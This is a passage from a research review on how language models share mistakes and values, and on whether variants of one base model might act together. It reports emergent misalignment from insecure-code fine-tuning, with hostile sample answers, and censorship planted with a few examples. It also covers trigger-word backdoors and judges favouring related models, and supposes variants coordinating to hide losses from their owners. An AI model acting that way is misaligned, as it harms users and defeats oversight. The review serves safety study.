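For example, suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and always put their full probability on one option. Both are right on 68% of the questions and both are wrong on 8%, and they choose the same wrong option on three-quarters of that 8%. Their observed agreement is 68% + 6% = 74%. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65.3%, so κ is (0.74 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.25. On Kim and colleagues' measure, they score 75%, compared with 33% by chance.

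Kim and colleagues' measure ignores how often both models are wrong. Two models could both be wrong on only one question in a thousand and still score 100% if they gave the same wrong answer each time. The measure is most relevant to people who use disagreement between models as a warning, because two models that give the same wrong answer don't alert the user to check it.

### Results from hundreds of models

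Kim and colleagues took their data from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers open models, including many fine-tunes, while Stanford's HELM covers mostly well-known models from larger companies, both open and closed. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement when the other features stay the same.

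| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance when both are wrong | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added by having the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by having the same architecture | 7.6 points | – |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

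Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict. A shared developer or architecture (the design of the network) increased agreement further. But on HELM, accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer, so two strong models from rival companies would typically share more wrong answers than two mediocre models from one company.

Goel and colleagues found the same pattern with their own measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the group, the more similar its mistakes were, on both sets of test questions. Similarity between models from the same developer can't explain this trend, because the comparison excluded those pairs.

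Errors in the tests may explain part of the trend. If the answer key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the true answer and be marked as making the same mistake. As models make fewer real mistakes, errors in the key account for a larger share of their recorded mistakes. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong options are nearly right, and that better models may prefer those. The models in both studies are more than a year old, and it's unclear whether the trend has continued in the much more capable ones released since.

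Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Every judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* therefore warns regulators that agreement among instances of one model, or among closely related models, isn't independent verification.

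### Hiring simulations

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market. Twenty models scored 60 CVs against job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none, because all the firms would interview the same quarter. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so their rejections were not necessarily mistakes.

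When firms used several models from one company, they excluded only somewhat more applicants than when they used a random mixture from all the companies. They excluded many more when they all used the same model. In this setting, the number of applicants excluded by related but different models was closer to the number for unrelated models than for copies of one model.

Diversity didn't always help the firms. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. As Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts, the best applicants were least likely to find a job when all the firms used the same model. These applicants did best when firms used each AI company's latest model. The latest models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Applicants who were hired were happier with their jobs when all firms used one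 model, because the people it ranked highly received many offers and could take the one they liked most.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) found less exclusion. The study tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt for each. The models were clearly similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. The firms in Kim and colleagues' study each rejected three-quarters of applicants, which makes universal rejection more likely and may account for part of the difference. Gorecki and Hardt also found that changing the prompt somewhat varied a single model's predictions, so products that run on identical weights can make somewhat different mistakes.

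### Shared errors in forecasts

Forecasting seems a good test of whether models make errors independently, because a question about the future has no answer to memorise. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from different developers. He subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast to get an error, and correlated the errors between models. The correlations were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concluded that the three models act as a single oracle with some noise.

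The questions had already been resolved, some as early as 2019, so the models could have learned the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and more than 95% confident. This flagged 27.1% of the questions, and removing them hardly changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78. But the filter can't catch a question that leaked to only one or two of the models.

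A more serious problem is that both errors in each pair contain the same outcome. Suppose that half the questions resolve as yes and two people guess at random, with guesses that are unrelated to each other or to events and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the guesses a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is:

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

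The 0.86 baseline for random guessers is higher than any of Spiro's figures. His models were much better than random guessers, so neither 0.86 nor zero is the right baseline for them. Spiro compares his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but this comparison is informative only if those studies calculated errors in the same way on similar questions. His better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

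### What counts as independence?

Baselines are also a problem for the leaderboard studies, because questions differ in difficulty. In the earlier example, two models were each wrong on 20% of questions and both wrong on 8%, twice what independence would predict. Suppose that neither model ever misses the easier half of the questions, and that each misses 40% of the harder half, independently of the other. Each is still wrong on 20% of all questions. Both are wrong on 16% of the harder half, which is 8% of all questions, so differences in difficulty alone would explain the entire excess.

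Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this point about the work of Kim and Goel and their colleagues. It is partly self-criticism, since Garg was one of Kim's co-authors and Raghavan had written the 2021 paper on monoculture with Kleinberg. They borrowed a standard formula from educational testing:

chance that model *j* gets item *i* right = Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, and *a*ᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ converts the result to a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula also accounts for wrong options that models in general tend to choose. When they applied it to the two leaderboards, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

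Goel and colleagues thought question difficulty was unimportant because models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on the hardest questions than on easier ones. But they were testing whether difficulty explains why similarity rises with accuracy, so their result doesn't settle whether a mixture of easy and hard questions makes independent models look related.

Nobody knows in advance how difficult a question is, so to allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues had to infer it from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the formula counts the affected questions as hard, and the shared fault doesn't show up in the results. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this on HELM with OpenAI's models, which seemed uncorrelated when analysed on their own, although they probably share designs and training data. When other companies' models were added, the correlation among OpenAI's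 models appeared. Shared faults are therefore hardest to detect when the models being analysed are least diverse.

Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any correlation. With ten models, for example, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers to a question. If the baseline allows a separate type of question for each pattern, it accounts for all the agreement between the models. The analyst therefore has to choose which causes of agreement to include in the baseline, because that choice can't be determined from the data.

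The HELM results were inconclusive about whether the models are a monoculture, but the Hugging Face results were clearer. When the analysis allowed models to have two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters that matched their origins, such as their family or contributor, and not their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. This is good evidence that related models share mistakes for reasons other than the difficulty of the questions.

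The choice of baseline matters less when comparing related and unrelated pairs of models than when measuring either group alone. If both groups answer the same questions, difficulty raises agreement in both. A user who relies on a second model as a backup cares how often both models fail, whatever the reason, and an unrelated backup won't help with a question that is hard for every available model.

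### Why separately trained models agree

Models also resemble each other on tasks with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models open-ended requests. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models often gave strikingly similar responses. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the metaphors described it as a river or a weaver. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Wenger and Kenett that language models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than people's. These similarities aren't mistakes, but accuracy or faulty answer keys can't easily explain them.

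Shared data is the most obvious explanation, since all the major developers train on large parts of the public internet. Cohen and colleagues explain why training more models on the same data may not help. Some mistakes come from chance events in training, such as random starting weights, and another training run may avoid them. Others come from gaps in the data, which may make every model trained on it fail in the same place. If a group makes up one in a thousand cases, the chance that a training set of 1,000 cases includes no one from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, however many models learn from it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 cases.

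Spiro found a hint that models learn their biases from human writing. Metaculus forecasts made before ChatGPT came out tended to be too high or too low on largely the same subjects as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87. But the correlation is based on only five subject categories, so it could easily be chance.

Post-training seems to make models more alike too. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon3 models from one developer with Llama and Mistral models of similar size and accuracy. One Falcon3 model is a transformer, the design most language models use, and the other uses a different design, Mamba. The table shows κ before and after the models were trained to follow instructions.

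| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama / Mistral | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama / Mistral | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.16 |

Among the base models, the two from the same developer were the most alike despite their different designs, which suggests that data matters more than architecture. After instruction tuning, every pair was more alike, and the Falcon3 transformer was more similar to the models from other developers than to its own developer's other model. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers use similar instruction data. This comparison involves only four models of each kind, but the trend across their 130 models also suggests that instruction tuning makes models more alike, since similarity rose faster with accuracy among instruction-tuned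 models than among base models.

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran's *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a related reason. They found that a model's output is less varied than its training data and, according to Kim and colleagues' summary, that training on human feedback makes this worse. If raters at different companies prefer the same kinds of answer, this training will narrow the companies' models in the same direction.

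Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which should spread mistakes. Experiments described earlier suggest that models from several families share more weaknesses when they learn from the same teacher. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the agreement on leaderboards comes from this practice, and doing so would be difficult because developers often don't disclose which models' outputs they used.

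Public records may miss other connections between models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. Separate training is very unlikely to produce agreement that close, so an undisclosed connection or an error in the leaderboard's data is a better explanation. Anyone counting developers would have listed the models as two independent systems.

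### How much a shared base adds

The best available estimate comes from Kim and colleagues' regression on the Hugging Face models, which predicts how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For two otherwise average models with different developers and architectures, the predicted rate is about 40%. It rises to 47% if they share an architecture and to 54% if they also share a developer. The rate expected by chance is 13%, so unrelated models are about 27 points above chance, and sharing both an architecture and a developer adds another 14.

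Models with the same architecture don't always share a base, however. Llama models of different sizes have the same architecture but no weights in common, and some developers train their own weights using another developer's architecture. Pairs like these probably lower the estimate. The regression also treats similar size as a separate cause of agreement, although most variants of one base are the same size. For both reasons, 7.6 points is probably too low for variants of the same base. But models with the same architecture often have similar training data too, so not all of the effect comes from inherited weights.

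Variants that differ little from their parent can make the same mistakes much more often than these averages indicate. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which can process images, is based on a text-only Llama model. On HELM, it and Llama 3.1 70B chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, so they would be nearly useless for checking each other's answers. A quantized copy should usually match its original at least as closely. The rate for heavily retrained variants could be anywhere between 97% and the rate for unrelated models.

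None of these studies isolates the effect of the base model. To do that, researchers could fine-tune several copies of one base and several separately trained bases of similar accuracy. They would use the same fine-tuning data for some models and different data for others, then compare the models' mistakes on the same questions. If models with a common base still shared many more mistakes when their fine-tuning data differed, inherited weights would be the likely cause. If common fine-tuning data mattered more, buying a model from another developer would do little to reduce shared mistakes unless that developer also used different data. The Pythia and OLMo models that Tang and colleagues used to study hidden preferences would suit a small version of this experiment, because their developers had already varied the starting weights and the training text separately.

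## How differently can variants of one base model behave?

Two variants can miss the same exam questions and still refuse different requests or give different political answers. Someone who counts them as separate systems for this reason could mean any of three things. The variants may differ by default, when people ask them ordinary questions. They may differ under pressure, when a user argues with them or the situation is unlike their training. Or they may differ in what someone could make them do with a prompt or more training. A hospital choosing between two variants cares mostly about default behaviour, while its security team also needs to know what an attacker could make each one do.

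### Insecure code and hostile answers

A small amount of training can greatly change a model's default behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to security, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

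The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a contract killing to a user fed up with her husband. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" here means only that another copy of GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated an answer harmful. The answers don't show that the model was pursuing a goal, and Betley and colleagues describe its behaviour as diffuse and not goal-directed.

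Betley and colleagues compared a model trained on insecure code with three other kinds of model. One learned from secure code. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its data had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. The third learned to comply with harmful requests. None of the three became hostile in the way the first model did. Because identical code had such different effects, the researchers suspect that the intention the answers seem to express matters most. The first model still usually refused openly harmful requests, so a standard test of refusals could easily miss the change.

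The effect also depends on the starting model. It was nearly absent in weaker models but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues found it in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and that it grew with model size in every family except Gemma. Cloud and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same checkpoint. If so, OpenAI's later training more than doubled the effect of the same data.

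Other kinds of training data have the same effect as insecure code. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports, and saw misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences from a model they had told to be evil. Unlike Cloud and colleagues, they left in numbers with bad associations. The trained model's answers were most often misaligned when a question had the same format as the training data. Similarly, asking for answers as Python code made every model trained on insecure code more misaligned, including some that had seemed normal before.

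### Cause and reversal

One explanation, from *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that fine-tuning on bad examples erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model with no safety training, and it became misaligned at a higher rate than its post-trained version did.

The exact rates in that comparison are unreliable. After training, the base model answered everything in code, so Betley and colleagues put their questions inside a small web program. One answer was a line of code that opened a pop-up saying "join my cult", which a judge could count as either insecure code or misalignment. But Betley and colleagues also summarise a similar finding by Wang and colleagues, that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than versions with it.

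A better-supported explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to play a hostile character it had already learned in pretraining. Several follow-up studies found directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to misaligned behaviour in general, including one that Wang and colleagues call a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this direction, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. When researchers suppressed such directions, during training or afterwards, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers.

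The change is also fairly easy to undo. Wang and colleagues found that further training on a smaller number of harmless examples greatly reduced misalignment, even when the examples covered a different narrow subject. They also found that misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. A company that fine-tunes on its own records therefore seems unlikely to produce a misaligned model by accident if only a few of the examples are bad. However, most of the datasets in these experiments are at least partly synthetic, so the effect of bad real-world data is less clear.

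These results count against Hubinger's view that fine-tuning a general model mostly specifies which task it should do. Fine-tuning on a narrow coding task changed how the model answered questions about marriage and boredom. The model trained on secure code, however, behaves much as his view predicts. The results also weaken his expectation that nearly all advanced systems will be aligned or nearly all misaligned, since one owner could make a hostile variant without changing any other variant of the same base.

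### DeepSeek-R1 and R1 1776

Developers can deliberately fine-tune a model to behave very differently from its parent. DeepSeek's R1, for example, avoids many political subjects that are sensitive in China. The American company Perplexity fine-tuned it to answer questions about them and released the result as R1 1776. According to Perplexity's model card, R1 1776 does about as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

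For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and gave them to related models. They counted an answer as censored if it was a refusal or a stock passage praising China. About 97% of R1's censored answers were these passages.

| Model | Relation to R1 | Share of prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 100% (the prompts were chosen for this) |
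| R1 1776 | Fine-tuned from R1 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Six smaller DeepSeek models | Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's answers | 0.15% to 0.30% |

R1 censored every prompt in the first set and R1 1776 censored none, but the way the prompts were selected guaranteed R1's score. Naseh and colleagues also wrote a second set of questions that covers 96 sensitive topics equally, which gives a fairer measure of R1. It censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 of the topics. Perplexity had trained R1 1776 on 40,000 prompts about some 300 censored subjects, so that model's score of zero shows what deliberate retraining can do, not how much variants usually differ.

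Adding censorship can take far less data than Perplexity used to remove it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion weights on the result. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan. Its scores on three mathematics and science tests stayed close to those of a model trained without the 30 answers, so a buyer comparing the two on such tests would not have noticed the censorship.

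A variant can also differ from its parent in one area and resemble it in others. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-3.3-70B and two reasoning models built on it, one from DeepSeek and one from Perplexity. The models refused similar requests about illegal activities but differed sharply on politics. DeepSeek's model refused many subjects that are sensitive in China, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.15% in the table for what appears to be the same model. The two teams found their questions in different ways, so the measured difference between variants may depend heavily on what the tester asks.

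Differences in behaviour don't always match differences in the published weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions about China with those of other, mostly Western models. The version DeepSeek released stood out in all ten categories of question, but the copy that Amazon hosts did not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two copies were almost indistinguishable. A host can add instructions or filters without changing a model, and outsiders often can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses R1 to make this point, and concludes that R1's censorship is neither a surface layer that can be cleanly removed nor a fixed part of the model.

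### Ordinary post-training

Perplexity and Betley and colleagues both set out to change particular behaviour, but variants can also diverge when their makers have no such aim. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) began with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been further trained on texts about compassion. One copy was then post-trained on general helpfulness and another on programming. On a test of moral attitudes towards animals, the programming copy scored 32 percentage points higher in English than the helpfulness copy. It scored 26 points higher in other languages, although all the post-training data was in English. Helpfulness training also lowered scores on a test of moral reasoning by 25.5 points.

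Neither developer in this story would have had any reason to test for compassion towards animals. The first copy lost much of that compassion through training on the kind of data most developers use to make a model pleasant to work with. In the experiment, though, researchers had added this value shortly before, and a value spread throughout the pretraining text might be harder to remove.

Post-training can also shift the political attitudes a model expresses. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks a model's expressed values through successive stages of post-training, and gives the example of a base model that is neutral about immigration and a final version that supports it. Together with the R1 comparison, this is good evidence that variants of one base can differ by default in ways that users would notice and care about. It doesn't show that most variants on the Hub differ in such ways, since many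 are quantized copies whose makers are trying to keep the model's behavior the same.

There is less evidence about behaviour under pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models abandon a moral or factual judgement when a user states a different opinion. Models built from the same base but given different post-training gave way on different items. The best predictor of where a finished model would give way was its own checkpoint from preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Models with different post-training from the same base were much worse predictors, and the base model was the worst.

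An almost finished model can be expected to resemble the finished one, so the base model's poor match with its variants is more informative. Somebody who tested only the base would learn little about which opinions its variants would give up. The result also suggests that a user who can talk one variant out of a correct answer may fail with another, which is what people want from a second system. But sycophancy tests apply only mild pressure. Models trained on one teacher's answers became vulnerable to the same attacks, as described earlier, so it isn't safe to assume that variants will have different weaknesses against a determined attacker.

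Some differences between variants appear only in unusual conditions. Betley and colleagues made models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular word. Such a model would look the same as a harmless variant of the same base model in any test that left the word out.

### How much comes from the base?

Researchers can compare the influence of the base model with that of later training by fine-tuning two base models on each of the same two datasets and examining all four results. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measuring 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that people also make. For example, a model shows the framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Each bias gets a score between −1 and 1, where 0 means no bias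 and a negative score means the opposite of the human error.

Itzhak and colleagues mainly studied OLMo-7B and T5-11B, an older model from Google. Before fine-tuning, both scored close to zero on a test of whether they judge a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is. After each trained on its usual instruction data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The researchers then swapped the data between the models and repeated the training with three random seeds. Across all the biases they tested, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two common datasets showed the same pattern.

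So a base can determine how a variant will behave even when the base shows no sign of that behaviour. But the experiment probably overstates the base's influence somewhat, because Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA for their main tests, which tends to preserve more of the original model than full fine-tuning does, and their datasets were general instructions not designed to change these biases.

How the credit is divided depends heavily on the choice of datasets. In this example with invented bias scores, datasets 1 and 2 contain ordinary instructions, and dataset 3 is meant to reduce the bias.

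| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Base B | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Suppose that a researcher uses only datasets 1 and 2. The averages for the two bases are 0.3 and −0.3, each 0.3 from the overall average of 0, and the averages for the two datasets are 0.1 and −0.1. The variance splits like this:

- due to the base: 0.3² = 0.09, or 90%
- due to the data: 0.1² = 0.01, or 10%

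With datasets 1 and 3, the averages for the bases and for the datasets are all 0.3 from the overall average, so the base and the dataset each account for 50%. The base's share has fallen from 90% to 50% even though the bases are the same. Whether most of a variant's behaviour comes from its base therefore always depends on the range of fine-tuning considered. The range in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment is closer to what a typical variant maker does, while Perplexity's retraining belongs with dataset 3.

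The contribution of fine-tuning also varies from one prompt to the next. *TuCo* (2025) splits the computation inside a fine-tuned model into a part from pretraining and a part from fine-tuning. The fine-tuning part was much smaller on ordinary web text than on the kind of conversation the developers had trained the model for. A variant may therefore stay closest to its base model on inputs its developers did not anticipate.

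Some values seem to come from the base model. In reinforcement learning, developers often score a model's answers with a reward model, a language model fine-tuned to predict what people prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models from different base families differed systematically in their values, even when they did equally well on a standard test. These differences could spread beyond the family, because a developer can use a Llama-based reward model to train a model built on a different base.

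### Predicting a variant's scores from its relatives

If variants resemble their parent models, knowing a variant's parent should help predict its performance. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, tested this on Hugging Face's leaderboard. One of their tests used 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family, about half of them fine-tunes and half merges. They fitted their methods to 105 models, adjusted the settings on another 20 and predicted the scores of the remaining 18.

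Their main method gives every model *u* a list of numbers *m*ᵤ and every question *i* a list *x*ᵢ, and estimates:

chance that model *u* answers question *i* correctly = σ(*m*ᵤ · *x*ᵢ)

Here σ turns the sum of the entry-by-entry products into a probability. A computer adjusts the lists until the estimates fit the known answers. This doesn't work for a new model with no known answers, so Tamura and colleagues added a penalty for each parent and child whose lists differ:

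penalty = λ × (sum of ‖*m*(parent) − *m*(child)‖² over all parent-child pairs)

The larger λ is, the more strongly the method assumes that children resemble their parents. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for this method and two others. A second test used 2,934 models of many designs and sizes.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B family | All 2,934 models |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted lists with the lineage penalty | 0.719 | 0.579 |
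| Average of the model's direct relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Neural network using size, design and type of model, without lineage | 0.460 | 0.256 |

Lineage clearly helps, but the gap between 0.719 and 0.460 overstates how much, because the two methods differ in other ways too. In their summary, Tamura and colleagues claim a gain of up to 7 to 10 percentage points in correlation over standard versions of the same kind of method. Even that figure may be imprecise, because the Qwen family had only 18 models to predict.

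The results vary by skill. Within the Qwen family, predicting a variant's score by averaging its relatives' scores gave a correlation of 0.612 on long reasoning problems and 0.433 on graduate-level science, but only 0.175 on following instructions. Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change the ability to follow instructions much more than they change specialised knowledge. That is plausible, but a correlation measures only how well the predictions track differences between variants, not how large those differences are. If all 18 variants scored nearly the same, their order would be mostly due to chance and the correlation would be low.

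None of these tests measures values or refusals. R1 and R1 1776 would score almost the same on them, so a method that can predict a variant's scores can't necessarily predict how it will behave.

### Do all variants share one repertoire?

People who regard variants as one system reply that pretraining gives a base model a huge range of possible behaviour, from polite assistant to hostile fanatic, and that later training only selects from it. On this view, anything one variant does could also be brought out in the others, so their differences are more like settings on one machine than differences between machines.

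A good deal of evidence suggests that post-training mostly adjusts what a base model already contains. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found internal patterns corresponding to five basic moral concerns from a well-known psychological theory in all seven base models it examined. Post-training strengthened or weakened these patterns but created no new ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites work in which post-training mostly changed a model's choice of stylistic words and seldom the substance of its answers. The "toxic persona" is also consistent with this, as is the fact that a few harmless examples can largely switch it off again.

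Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 answered questions on ten groups of topics at full precision but refused them after compression to 8 bits. Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to customers, and fixed the problem in April 2025. Rounding the weights can't have taught the model what the Chinese government objects to. The retraining must have made the old behaviour less likely without removing it, so a small disturbance was enough to bring it back.

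The second half of the reply is harder to accept as an argument about variants in particular, because the moral patterns appeared in all seven base models, and emergent misalignment appears in Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's models. If a common repertoire were enough to make two models one system, almost every large language model would belong to the same system, even those that share no weights.

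The protection a difference between variants gives also depends on how hard the difference is to remove. If a user can remove it by typing one sentence, it gives little protection. If removing it takes fine-tuning on thousands of examples, it protects against a customer who can only send the model messages, but not against a thief who has the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of task complexity, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a chosen score, could quantify this difficulty. By such a measure, R1 and R1 1776 might differ greatly for their users but only slightly for anyone able to train them.

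The claim that variants differ in what they can be made to do is the weakest of the three for light fine-tunes, because training on a small dataset can reverse many of the differences in either direction. It is stronger for variants that have had long reinforcement learning or have learned from a much better teacher model, because other variants of the same base model may lack the skill itself, not just the tendency to use it.

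Nobody seems to have tested directly whether one variant's trait is easier to produce in another variant of the same base than in an unrelated model. An experimenter could find the smallest prompt or training set that produces the trait in each, using an unrelated model of similar ability. Subliminal learning works best between models with the same base, which suggests that the second variant would need less than the unrelated model, at least when the training data comes from the variant that has the trait.

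## Would variants of one base model act together?

Systems can behave alike without acting together. If a thousand firms trade shares with variants of one base model, and every variant sells on the same news, the price may crash even though the variants have had no contact with each other. Variants might also favour each other, which is different from behaving alike. For example, a variant auditing another variant's trades might pass a mistake that it would flag in an unrelated model's. Variants that coordinate would go further, adjusting their actions to each other to pursue a shared goal, such as hiding losses from their owners.

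Many variants would become one actor only if they coordinated. Hubinger expected similar AIs to coordinate easily, but evidence that variants share mistakes or rate each other highly doesn't show that he was right. Keeping variants from communicating should make coordination harder, but it wouldn't stop them from separately deciding to sell at the same time.

### Judges that favour their relatives

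Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues described earlier, every judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own. In a related problem called preference leakage, a judge gives a student model higher marks because the student was trained on text written by the judge or a related model.

A judge model can give related models higher marks without any loyalty to them. A judge that wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia will accept "Sydney" from any model, but related models are more likely to give that answer. A judge may also prefer a student model's phrasing because the student learned it from the judge's own text. An experimenter could test for loyalty by showing a judge the same answers, attributed sometimes to a related model and sometimes to an unrelated one. If the marks changed, the supposed relationship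 would be the cause, since the text stayed the same.

Both kinds of bias let errors through. If a judge merely makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, giving it the correct answer should largely fix its scores. But a judge that was deliberately favouring a related model could ignore the correct answer, which would be a step towards coordination.

### Why similar agents might cooperate

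The theoretical argument for coordination usually starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one agent's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

An agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other agent does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). If both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

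Now suppose the agent knows that the other one thinks very much as it does, so that their choices match with probability *p*. If it takes its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, it expects:

- from cooperating: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- from defecting: 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, where *p* is the chance that the other agent makes the same choice. This means *p* must be above 5/7, or about 71%. If *p* is 90%, the agent expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. If *p* is 50%, the agent's choice is no evidence of what the other will do, and it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

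This reasoning belongs to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theorists reject it because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. On their view, the other agent will cooperate with some probability *q* that the agent can't change. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*, so defecting is always better by 1 + *q*. They compare the evidential reasoner to someone who avoids the doctor because people who rarely see one tend to be healthy, even though staying away would only be good news about that person's health and wouldn't improve it.

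The causal argument seems least convincing for exact copies. Two instances with identical weights and prompts, and no randomness in how they choose words, will give the same answer, so one can't cooperate while the other defects. Functional decision theory, a more recent view, treats their choice as the result of a single computation that both copies run, so it recommends cooperating. Fine-tuned variants are no longer identical, so their choices are only correlated, and that correlation could be strong or weak for the particular choice they face.

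Oesterheld and colleagues found a way to get cooperation that even a causal decision theorist can accept. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player submits a policy, such as a computer program, instead of choosing an action directly. The policies receive a number that measures how much they differ, and each follows one strategy if the number is below its threshold and another if it is above.

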